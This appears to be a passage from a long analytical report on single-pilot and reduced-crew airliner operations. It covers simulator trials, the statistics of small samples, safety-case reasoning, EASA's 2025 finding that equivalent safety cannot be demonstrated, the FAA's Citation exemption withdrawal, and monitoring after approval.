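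The drive-shaft results are less conclusive, because two-pilot crews would get at least three of the five correct first choices about 18% of the time even if crew size made no difference. Having two pilots did not guarantee safety, since two of the six two-pilot crews never ran the right checklist and two let the cabin lose pressure. None of the three single pilots whose cabins lost pressure put on an oxygen mask.

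*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the results for all six failures, which Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA published in 2017. When something failed, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than the other crews and dropped tasks to cope. They also made more errors than crews with a resting pilot, although the researchers had not finished analysing the errors. All the pilots flying alone still landed safely. The pilots rated normal flights completely or almost completely acceptable with a resting colleague, but unacceptable alone. When something failed, they generally rated both smaller crews unacceptable.

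The trial was harder on the smaller crews than a real operation might be, because the cockpit had no new aids and the pilots had no training in flying a 737 alone. But it was also easier, because the resting captain had not been asleep and did not have to come from a bunk.

### The A350 trial

The two EASA-funded trials came closer to the manufacturers' proposals. The test plan on EASA's website limits the trials to eMCO, and neither included normal two-pilot crews for comparison.

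*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine crews who flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain always took the rest period while the less senior pilot flew alone. Everyone knew that events would cut the planned 150-minute segment short, and the captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping. After returning to the cockpit, they were supposed to watch without helping until 15 minutes after being called back.

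In the first scenario, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. The cabin crew reported each change by telephone. Meanwhile Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport, closed because of strong crosswinds. The lone pilots had no rule for when to wake the captain. Four did so after the first or second call, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. The pilots who woke the captain early expected more work and wanted time to discuss it. Those who waited tended to be more experienced and put more weight on reaching the destination.

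The wrong diversion mentioned earlier happened in this scenario, when one first officer turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. The returning captain asked controllers for directions there too. The first officer discovered his mistake only while explaining the situation to the captain, and they diverted to Faro instead. The change added just a few minutes, but a crew that noticed during the approach would have had much more to do. Although the captain had not caught the error, his presence helped because it made the first officer go through his reasoning again. In another crew, the captain initially chose Lisbon because he had missed the notice about the airport.

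In the second scenario, a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated and a second lost its fluid just as the captain returned. The first warning was on the list of reasons to end the segment, and all nine pilots called the captain within about three minutes. They all switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because another warning sounded. He blamed the mistake on his workload.

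The lone pilots rated their mental workload much higher during the hydraulic failure than in the medical scenario, with medians of 7.9 and 3 out of 10. But two pilots rated the hydraulic failure 10 and two rated it 0, so in a trial with nine crews, researchers could easily mistake a difference between individuals for an effect of crew size. The ratings may also understate the work of flying alone, because six of the captains began helping before the 15 minutes were over. Several pilots thought the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

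Across both scenarios, the lone pilot began a diversion in eight of the 18 runs before the captain was allowed to take part. In four of those eight, the crew later changed the airport. This shows how often a second opinion altered a decision, though it doesn't prove the first choice was unsafe. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations for the hydraulic failure. Without it, the calculations ruled out every nearby airport and left only London, about an hour further away, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether the omission was deliberate.

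The pilots' self-ratings were a poor guide to their awareness. In the hydraulic scenario, the returning captains rated their understanding higher than the lone pilots rated theirs, with medians of 46.9 and 32.8 on a scale that runs to 70, although the captains had missed the first failure and everything the other pilot had done about it. They may have caught up quickly from the displays, as many said, but pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of.

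### The A320 trial and the engine fire

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe the other trial, in which pilots were allowed to sleep, in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*. They planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but in ten months they found only five crews, and each took part once. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after three to four hours of sleep. From 6:30 a.m. the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

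Two crews completed the full 150-minute segment. For the other three, unexpected news that the destination airport had closed interrupted the segment after 67 minutes. The captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes after the news. The crews that completed the segment faced the same airport closure and engine fire about 40 minutes after it ended.

The 80% figure comes from four of the five crews, in which the pilot flying reported high fatigue during the solo segment. After an hour and a half, the two captains who flew alone for the full time averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale on which seven counts as high. Several of the lone pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They were also bored, and passed the time partly by counting down to the next questionnaire.

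These results show that a lone pilot can become dangerously tired, but they don't show how much of the tiredness came from being alone. The pilots had slept little, and the trial's rules forbade the coffee and snacks they would normally have used to stay awake. A normal crew might also have been exhausted after the same short night. The benefit for the pilots who slept was uncertain too. The two who had the full segment slept for 99 minutes on average, but afterwards only one was clearly less tired than his captain.

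Crews dealt with the engine fire about equally fast in both groups, up to the last step.

| Step after the fire warning | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer awake for about 4 minutes (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
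| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Most of the difference in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and that step is not urgent. The trial can't show that waking up suddenly is harmless, because it gave sleep inertia little chance to slow the crews. The first officer was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The researchers arranged this because otherwise the captain might have finished the urgent steps while the first officer was still waking up. The trial therefore didn't measure the most dangerous minutes, when the sleeper has to wake, understand the alarm and perhaps get to the cockpit from a bunk.

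The times also measure the crew as a whole, including a captain who had been awake throughout. One of the three first officers who had just woken felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. His times look normal despite the missing cross-check. Rutten and colleagues note that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, and that the interrupted sleepers whose sleep they could record had woken from light sleep. A more informative trial would start the fire while the first officer was in deep sleep, include a normal crew, and record wrong actions as well as times.

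### Becoming a crew again

The pilots in the interrupted A320 crews said that working as a crew again was difficult and took longer than usual. They attributed this partly to sleepiness and partly to the first officer's long absence from the flight. The final eMCO report by Rutten and colleagues points out that nobody had given these crews a procedure for the handover briefing, so providing one might solve part of the problem.

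A procedure alone may not be enough. The A350 crews had a written checklist for the briefing, but in the medical scenario two of the nine skipped it and one never finished it. Some captains said the displays showed them the state of the aircraft but not what the other pilot had already done.

In the NASA trial, this gap led to an error. After the hydraulic leak, a first officer had the right checklist open in his lap but didn't tell the returning captain where to begin. The captain assumed that the earlier steps were complete and started further down. As a result, the crew never switched off the hydraulic pumps or turned on the standby rudder system. The electric pump could have burned out or caught fire, and the rudder had less backup for the rest of the flight.

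A useful handover has to cover what failed, which steps are complete, what the lone pilot has decided and what is still open. Rutten and colleagues note that a returning pilot who hears the lone pilot's diagnosis may adopt it. To keep some independence, the returning pilot could first read the warnings and the status page, then hear the history, and only then discuss the diagnosis. The researchers recommend that the crew repeat the choice of airport from the beginning if there is time. The aircraft could help by recording completed steps, and one captain suggested a summary box on the returning pilot's display.

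### Support from the ground or from software

A remote pilot who joins a flight in trouble faces much the same problem as a pilot returning from rest. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre began studying single-pilot airliners in 2012. NASA slides list the options as cockpit automation, a human at a ground station, or both. Johnson reports in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* that ground operators could step in even when they knew little about the flight beforehand. This is encouraging for remote support, because an operator who watches several flights can't follow all of them closely. But people in an experiment know that a call is likely, and an operator on a quiet night shift might respond much more slowly than they did.

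The A350 pilots wanted software that would suggest diversion airports based on the weather, the runway and any failures. It would give a lone pilot a second opinion. The trials described above used existing cockpits, so they can't show whether such software would make up for the missing colleague.

To test an AI assistant properly, researchers would need four groups: one pilot and two pilots, each with and without the assistant. Comparing one pilot who has the assistant with two who don't would show whether the reduced crew performs as well as today's. Comparing one and two pilots who all have the assistant would show what the second pilot still adds, which the unions want to know. As in any test of persuasive advice, the assistant should sometimes be wrong, for instance because it has not received a closure notice.

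### What a clean result is worth

Suppose every crew in a trial succeeds. If crews really fail with probability p, the chance that n independent crews all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small trials, so the table gives exact values.

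| Crews tested, none of which failed | Upper bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty crews without a failure would therefore still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost one flight in seven. All six single pilots in NASA's hydraulic leak scenario landed safely, but the true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

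The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two. The two simulated crashes in 800 British exercises give an upper bound of about 0.8%, which supports the more cautious figure in the 1% rule.

Comparing two arrangements takes even more crews. If 5% of normal crews made a certain error and 10% of reduced crews did, researchers would need about 430 crews of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is therefore not evidence of equivalence. An applicant should state in advance how much worse the reduced crew can acceptably perform, and test enough crews to rule out a larger difference.

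The 30 million accident-free hours needed for a target of one in 10 million came from the same rule. A target of one in a billion requires about three billion hours, which would take the airline with 100 aircraft more than 6,000 years to fly.

Simulators shorten testing because researchers can skip the uneventful hours and start with the failure. If service records show that a failure happens once in a million hours, the crew can mishandle it once in 1,000 times and still meet a limit of once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this takes 3,000 runs in which the crew handles the failure correctly, instead of three billion hours of testing. The result applies only to that failure, and it depends on the simulator reproducing everything that makes the failure difficult.

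At the rate the Braunschweig trial found volunteers, recruiting even 300 crews would take 50 years. That trial covered only the pilots' expenses. The A350 trial paid each pilot €500 and recruited nine crews, so money would help. A better source is the regular simulator training that airline pilots already have to do, which is where the British data came from. Airlines could add a standard solo exercise and pool the results, although pilots would soon tell each other what to expect.

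### What simulators can establish

One bad run can reveal a problem but not how common it is. The diversion to a closed airport, the unnoticed descent and the missed hydraulic steps give designers something specific to fix. Small trials can also detect large effects on things that happen in every run, such as the time to start a checklist, but they are nearly useless for proving that a system is safe from rare errors.

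Simulator trials leave out some influences on pilots, however many crews take part. Nearly all the A350 pilots mentioned the social pressure against waking a colleague without good reason, especially when the colleague is the captain. In service, interrupting a pilot's rest could also upset the schedule for the remaining solo segments. If the airline had relied on that rest to extend the pilots' working hours, the flight might have to divert. Captains in the A320 trial hesitated to end the segment even though none of this was at stake and they quickly realised that the closed airport required it.

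Simulators also do not reproduce the fear a real fire would cause. That fear might sharpen a sleepy pilot's thinking or overwhelm it, and Rutten and colleagues found little research on which is more likely. A single day in a simulator also cannot reproduce years of solo segments in which nothing goes wrong. Pilots with that experience might check the instruments less often or wait longer before calling for help, and airlines could observe these habits only after they had begun flying with reduced crews.

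## Building and judging the safety case

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a reduced-crew operation before anyone can observe how years of solo flying change pilots' habits. The applicant therefore has to use the hazard analysis, software assurance and simulator trials together to make a reasoned prediction of the operation's safety. Applicants usually present this as a safety case, which is an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

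### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim and divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Alves and colleagues give an example from software. Test results and a record of how engineers chose the tests support the subclaim that the testing was adequate. Version records support the subclaim that the tested program is the one on the aircraft. If both subclaims hold, the claim that the installed software is correct also holds.

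Someone has to judge whether each piece of evidence is strong enough. The reasoning that joins the subclaims must also have no gaps. Without the version records, for example, the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the tests were excellent.

Current aviation standards leave much of this reasoning unstated. DO-178C, the software standard, lists what developers must do and what evidence they must produce, but doesn't explain why this makes the software safe. That has worked for familiar kinds of software because the industry has decades of experience with them. Nobody has such experience with reduced-crew airliners, so an applicant needs to write out the safety argument.

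The applicant must also state any assumptions, such as that the autopilot stays engaged, and look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. Suppose the claim is that lone pilots choose suitable diversion airports. If a pilot heads for a closed airport during a trial, that rebuts the claim. If the pilots in the trial knew that an airport would close, that undercuts the claim, which may still be true but has less support from the trial.

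### A safety case for one solo segment

The top claim for a single eMCO cruise segment could be that flying solo for up to 150 minutes, in a given aircraft on a given route, is at least as safe overall as flying the same segment with two pilots. The case would assume that the flight meets the manufacturers' conditions for starting a segment, such as having the autopilot engaged.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Example of a defeater |
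|---|---|---|
| The lone pilot stays alert and can do the routine work | Fatigue and workload measurements from lone pilots and from equally tired crews of two | Pilots doze off in the second hour |
| Pilot and aircraft can handle any failure until help arrives | Trials of the worst failures, and tests of whatever replaces the cross-check | One fault disables both the autopilot and the alert that should report it |
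| If the pilot is incapacitated, the aircraft detects this and flies on safely | Detection rates for sudden and subtle incapacitation, and assurance of the autopilot | A confused pilot keeps answering the prompts |
| The resting pilot can return in time to help | Trials that wake pilots from deep sleep in a bunk | The pilot returns quickly but misunderstands the failure |
| Crews start and end solo segments when they should | Procedures, training and records of what crews actually do | First officers put off waking the captain |

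The applicant also has to show that these five subclaims cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call a supporting statement of this kind a side-claim. In an argument divided by hazards, the side-claim is that the analysts found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination, such as the lone pilot being ill when the cabin loses pressure. A diligent analysis with a recognised method, such as STPA, would be evidence for the side-claim.

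Small doubts about several subclaims add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of five subclaims and the doubts are independent, confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 75%, because five doubts of 5% can add up to 25%. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need to be 99% confident in each subclaim. These percentages measure confidence in the argument, not the probability of an accident.

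### The ARIAS framework

In the ARIAS project, Alves and colleagues extended the safety case well beyond the aircraft to include the development process, flight rules, maintenance, and the distribution of new charts and procedures. Existing assessments largely take these activities for granted because people carry them out. An automated crew member would also have to receive and apply new charts and procedures, so the safety case has to show that the pilot and the machine will have the same information.

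The hazard analysis shapes the requirements and the architecture. Simulation, testing and formal proofs then provide evidence about the design. For functions that are hard to verify, such as those built with machine learning, the framework relies heavily on the runtime monitor that compares the flight with a model of safe flying. The top claim then becomes that the operation is safe as long as it satisfies the model. This claim needs proof that good flights seldom or never violate the model and that every unsafe departure from good flight violates it.

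Alves and colleagues want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that applicant and regulator have searched so thoroughly that they cannot think of any defeater, which is new information that would change the decision. They also want people to challenge the case, because its writers will tend to look for evidence that supports it. When the surroundings are too unpredictable for a complete search, Alves and colleagues would accept a subclaim that openly allows for unknown defeaters. No evidence can support such a subclaim, so it leaves "an ugly and visible incompleteness". Showing the gap is better than hiding it, because the regulator can then decide whether to accept it, but they would rather improve the system until no gap remains.

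### From prior confidence to a prediction

Rushby's formula for failure-free operation starts from P, the probability that the software has no faults. A good safety case justifies a high P. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains how to combine P with hours of operation without a failure.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how often a hidden fault would cause a failure. If it did so very often, it would already have shown up. If it did so extremely rarely, it would probably cause no trouble soon. The worst case is somewhere in between, and a method called conservative Bayesian inference uses that case for its prediction. With n hours completed and m hours to come:

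chance of no failure in the next m hours = [P + (1 − P) × (1 − F)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − F)ⁿ]

F is the chance that faulty software fails in any given hour, and the method chooses the F that gives the lowest result.

Suppose assessors are 95% confident that an autopilot's software has no critical faults, and it has run for 10,000 hours without a failure. They want a prediction for the next 100,000 hours. The worst F is then about one failure in 41,000 hours, and the calculation runs as follows:

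1. Before the test, there is a 5% chance that the software is faulty.
2. Faulty software would get through 10,000 hours 78% of the time. After the successful test, the chance that the software is faulty falls only to about 4%.
3. If it is faulty, it has a 91% chance of failing during the next 100,000 hours.
4. The chance of a failure is therefore about 3.6%, and the chance of none is at least 96.4%.

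The table gives the same lower limit for other starting points.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | As many hours again | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that a system that has completed a test without failure has about a 50% chance of running for the same number of hours again without failure, if the test is the only evidence.

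The airline with 100 aircraft would fly the next 100,000 solo hours in just over five months. If nothing failed, the 110,000 hours flown by then would support a prediction for another 1.1 million hours, which would take nearly five years to fly. Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works this way in effect.

A 3.6% chance of a critical failure within months is far too high for an airliner. More testing would improve the prediction for the next few months, but the long-term prediction can't rise much above the prior confidence. The applicant therefore has to build most of that confidence before the first passenger flight. The method is also deliberately pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the method's predictions approach those of ordinary Bayesian statistics as assessors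 specify their prior beliefs more fully, but assessors then have to justify the added beliefs.

### Objections to the calculation

The prior is the hardest number to justify. Rushby and colleagues suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met certain DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They also suggested counting the systems in service that had never had such a failure, and acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for level D, but these counts are not enough to determine whether P is 0.9 or 0.999, and there is even less evidence for estimating P for a trained neural network.

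Test hours may also be similar to one another, but the simple formula treats them as independent. A thousand calm flights over the same ocean provide much less information than a thousand varied ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can even become less confident as successes accumulate. This may be because a very long run of successes can be a sign that the tests are all alike.

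The most important objection for eMCO is that some functions rarely operate. The autopilot works throughout a solo segment, so each hour tests it. The automatic response to a pilot's collapse would be needed only once every four or five years in this fleet, so uneventful hours should not count as successes for that function. The applicant would have to test it with simulated collapses and show that they resemble real ones.

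Software updates raise a similar problem, since a new version has no service record of its own. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying evidence over from the old version of a self-driving car's software, for example by assuming that the update was an improvement. An applicant would have to support that assumption, because updates can introduce faults.

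### Assurance 2.0

Researchers have proposed many techniques for calculating confidence in a whole safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples.

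Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques tried to measure confidence and check the logic at the same time. In their own approach, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), assessors first check that the argument is sound and only then estimate how much confidence it deserves. They also record the defeaters they considered and any remaining doubts they decided to accept.

The approach also separates what evidence measures from what the applicant wants to conclude. In the A320 trial, for example, crews began fighting an engine fire about equally fast whether the first officer had been awake for a few minutes or about an hour. An applicant would want to conclude that a pilot can safely help straight after waking, but the trial did not test pilots that soon after waking.

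Good evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking this with measures such as:

weight of evidence = log₁₀ [chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false]

Suppose the claim is that lone pilots mishandle a certain failure 1% of the time, and the alternative is that they mishandle it 10% of the time. The chance of six successful runs out of six is 94% if the claim is true and 53% if the alternative is true. The ratio is only 1.8, which gives a weight of 0.25. With 29 successful runs, the ratio is about 16 and the weight is 1.2. Each new piece of the same kind of evidence is also less surprising than the last, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise looking for a different kind, such as an analysis of the design after a series of tests.

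Deciding how much weight is enough still takes judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, notes that practitioners must set their own thresholds. An applicant and a regulator should agree on these before the trials, while neither knows which threshold would favour approval.

### The 2025 EASA study as a safety case

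The June 2025 report by Rutten and colleagues is the most complete public attempt to judge eMCO. It groups cruise scenarios under four tasks: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. For each scenario, the researchers asked what would change with one pilot at the controls. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, the pilot survey and the two simulator trials.

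In ten scenarios, from a fuel leak to a sudden airspace closure, something had to replace the lost cross-check. The researchers found no substitute that would cover all the tasks and decisions involved. The other main subclaims also lacked support.

| Subclaim | What the researchers found | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something replaces the cross-check | Systems could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision | No complete solution to assess |
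| Equipment detects incapacitation as well as a colleague would | Available equipment is slower and less accurate, especially for subtle cases | Evidence against the claim, for present equipment |
| A pilot who has just woken can help safely | Impairment can last up to 35 minutes and varies in ways nobody can yet predict | Too uncertain to set rules |
| The lone pilot stays alert | Most crews in one small trial reported high fatigue, but there is little research on long periods alone in a cockpit | Cause for concern, with no two-pilot comparison |
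| The lone pilot can remain at the controls | Pilots usually take a toilet break about every two hours, and some needs cannot wait | A known conflict without a full solution |

Having to stay seated raises concerns beyond toilet breaks. The lone pilot would need to keep a lap belt fastened throughout the segment in case of sudden turbulence, so could not stand up to stretch. Rutten and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether sitting still for so long during eMCO would increase the risk of blood clots.

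The study's largest limitation is that the manufacturers did not show the researchers the systems they were developing. They said that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, for example, but not how the monitoring would work or what it could detect, and they gave no details of the equipment that would support briefings between pilots. Rutten and colleagues therefore could not estimate how well these systems would work. This limits what the finding implies about future aircraft, but a regulator can't give credit for equipment that nobody has described.

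The final report also has no entry for the hazard of unreliable air data, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident, although the baseline framework treats it as a separate scenario. An applicant who used the study as a template would have to add that entry.

### Not demonstrated and shown unsafe

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not conclude that eMCO would cause more accidents, which would have required a comparison with normal two-pilot crews.

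Their finding on incapacitation detection comes closest to a rebuttal, because it is evidence of weaker protection in one scenario, though not of higher total risk. For cross-checks, the argument is merely incomplete.

The applicant must prove that the operation is safe, so a missing part of the safety case is enough reason to refuse approval. A manufacturer can fill that gap with a new system and a good test of it, whereas evidence that the operation is dangerous would call for a change to the operation itself. Unions can fairly cite the study as a reason not to approve eMCO now, but not as proof that it could never be safe.

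EASA applies the verdict specifically to eMCO with current cockpits, which is narrower than some headlines suggested. AIN quotes it as applying to "one-pilot crew operations". The project identified only preliminary risks for SiPO, where the gaps in the argument would be harder to fill.

### Proving the equipment with two pilots first

EASA now wants manufacturers to prove smart-cockpit functions, such as incapacitation detection, in normal two-pilot service before it considers whether those functions could support a smaller crew.

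Testing the equipment before removing the second pilot is sensible, because that pilot protects the flight during the trial and provides a standard for judging the equipment. At the pilot survey's rate of one subtle incapacitation per 435 flight hours, 100 aircraft flying a total of 450,000 hours a year would produce about 1,000 episodes. If a detector had to catch at least 99.6% of them, catching about 750 in a row would show with 95% confidence that it met the requirement. The trial could therefore take less than a year if pilots reported every episode. Many would not, out of loyalty to a colleague or fear for their own licence, and the trial would also miss episodes that neither pilot noticed.

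Two-pilot service can also reveal false alarms and technical faults, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone or whether a sleepy colleague can return in time. Answering those questions would still require simulator trials, followed by a limited introduction of solo flying.

A successful smart cockpit could also raise the standard that eMCO has to meet. If the new equipment makes two pilots safer, one pilot using it might be as safe as today's crews but less safe than two pilots using it. EASA's project description compares reduced crews with "today's two-pilot operations". By the time anyone applies for approval, those operations may no longer be the safest alternative, and the regulator will have to decide which comparison to use.

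The route has no firm end date because the rulemaking task is on hold. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* extends the existing strategic priorities to the end of 2026 while the agency reviews its approach to the plan. The three priorities it adds cover big data, simpler rules and European airspace management, and none of them concerns smaller crews.

### The Citation exemptions

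An approval can go wrong long after a regulator grants it. In 1984, the FAA first exempted certain Cessna Citation business jets from the two-pilot requirement. These jets were certified under Part 25, the standards for large aircraft, but closely related models certified under Part 23, the standards for smaller ones, could fly with one pilot if they had the right equipment. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency reasoned that no data specifically showed the Part 23 jets with one pilot to be less safe than the Part 25 jets with two. It also expected the exemption to save operators money and produce data for possible general rules.

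A lack of evidence of harm was a reason for the original approval, but in 2025 EASA chose to wait for evidence of safety.

The FAA later granted exemptions to training providers, which trained and tested pilots and then signed their logbooks. In 2024, after learning that some companies were training pilots under other companies' exemptions, the agency began a detailed review. It found incomplete records, flight training done in a ground device instead of an aircraft, and improper tests, some with falsified records. Thirteen of the 14 providers with exemptions under Part 61, the general rules for pilot training and certification, lost their exemption or could not extend it because they had broken its conditions or failed to answer the FAA's requests for information.

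One pilot was tested improperly six months before a crash in May 2025 that killed all six people aboard. Investigators have not yet determined the cause, so the crash isn't evidence that the improper test or the lack of a second pilot caused it.

The FAA also compared single-pilot Citations over 18 years and found that the Part 25 jets, flown under exemption, had about twice the accident rate of the Part 23 jets. But this rate is per aircraft, not per flight hour. The hourly rates would be about equal if each exempted jet flew twice as many hours as each Part 23 jet, whereas the exempted jets' hourly rate would be about four times as high if they flew half as many.

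Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison can't show how removing the second pilot affected safety. Measuring that effect would require accident rates for the same Part 25 models flown by two pilots in similar use. The exemptions were supposed to provide data, but after more than 40 years the FAA still lacked the basic figures for judging its decision and had to make assumptions about how many pilots were aboard.

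The training failures justify the withdrawal better than the accident rate does. The exemptions assumed that pilots would receive particular training and tests, but the review found that many providers had not delivered them. This undercuts the argument for the exemptions whether or not the accident rate was really double.

The arrangement's design was also flawed, because the training provider held the exemption while the pilot who relied on it might never hear that it had ended. The FAA contrasts this with exemptions for airlines, which remain responsible for their pilots. An eMCO approval should likewise belong to the airline, which controls schedules and training and can stop solo flying at once.

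Industry groups questioned the FAA's data and asked the agency to suspend the withdrawal. Ryan (2026), in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, reports that in October FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said he was open to a new route that combined extra training with changes to the aircraft. He insisted on at least an equivalent level of safety and gave no timetable. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that the route could be a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. The applicant would have to present evidence about the modified aircraft, and that evidence would be a firmer basis than the lack of data that supported the first exemption.

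### Monitoring after approval

Accidents are too rare to provide a timely warning. If the target for solo flying were one fatal accident in 10 million hours, the airline with 100 aircraft, flying 225,000 solo hours a year, would expect one about every 44 years. The airline therefore needs to count more frequent events that would show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. The table uses the same annual hours and figures from earlier examples.

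| Assumption in the safety case | Events expected in a year |
|---|---|
| One solo segment in 100 ends early for a toilet break | 900 |
| The detector wakes the resting pilot by mistake 10 times in a million hours | About 2 |
| A lone pilot collapses once in a million hours | About 0.2 |
| One fatal accident occurs in 10 million hours | About 0.02 |

The airline could check the first assumption within weeks. It would expect 75 such interruptions a month, and random variation would rarely push the number above 100. The false alarms would take a few years to assess, and the last two rows can't serve as early warnings. Other useful measures include how often cameras detect drowsiness, how long pilots take to respond to alerts, and how soon they call a colleague when a segment should end. The aircraft should record these automatically where possible, because a pilot who waited too long may not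 report it.

NASA is developing a broader version of this idea called in-time aviation safety management. Such a system would collect data from many sources, assess whether risk was rising, and help people or automation respond before an accident. "In time" could mean seconds for a failing sensor or months for a gradual change in crew behaviour. Runtime monitors cover the shorter timescales. An airline would also need to detect slow changes, such as experienced lone pilots checking the instruments less often each year.

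Alves and colleagues also want regular reviews of the assurance process itself, because technology, procedures and rules will change during an aircraft's life. For example, if records showed that pilots took twice as long to return from rest as the trials had suggested, the airline would have to correct the hazard analysis and the safety case.

The approval should state in advance which results would require solo flying to be restricted or suspended, and who has the authority to do it. Once an airline has built its schedules and rosters around smaller crews, bringing back the second pilot will be expensive, and there will be pressure to explain away a bad result.
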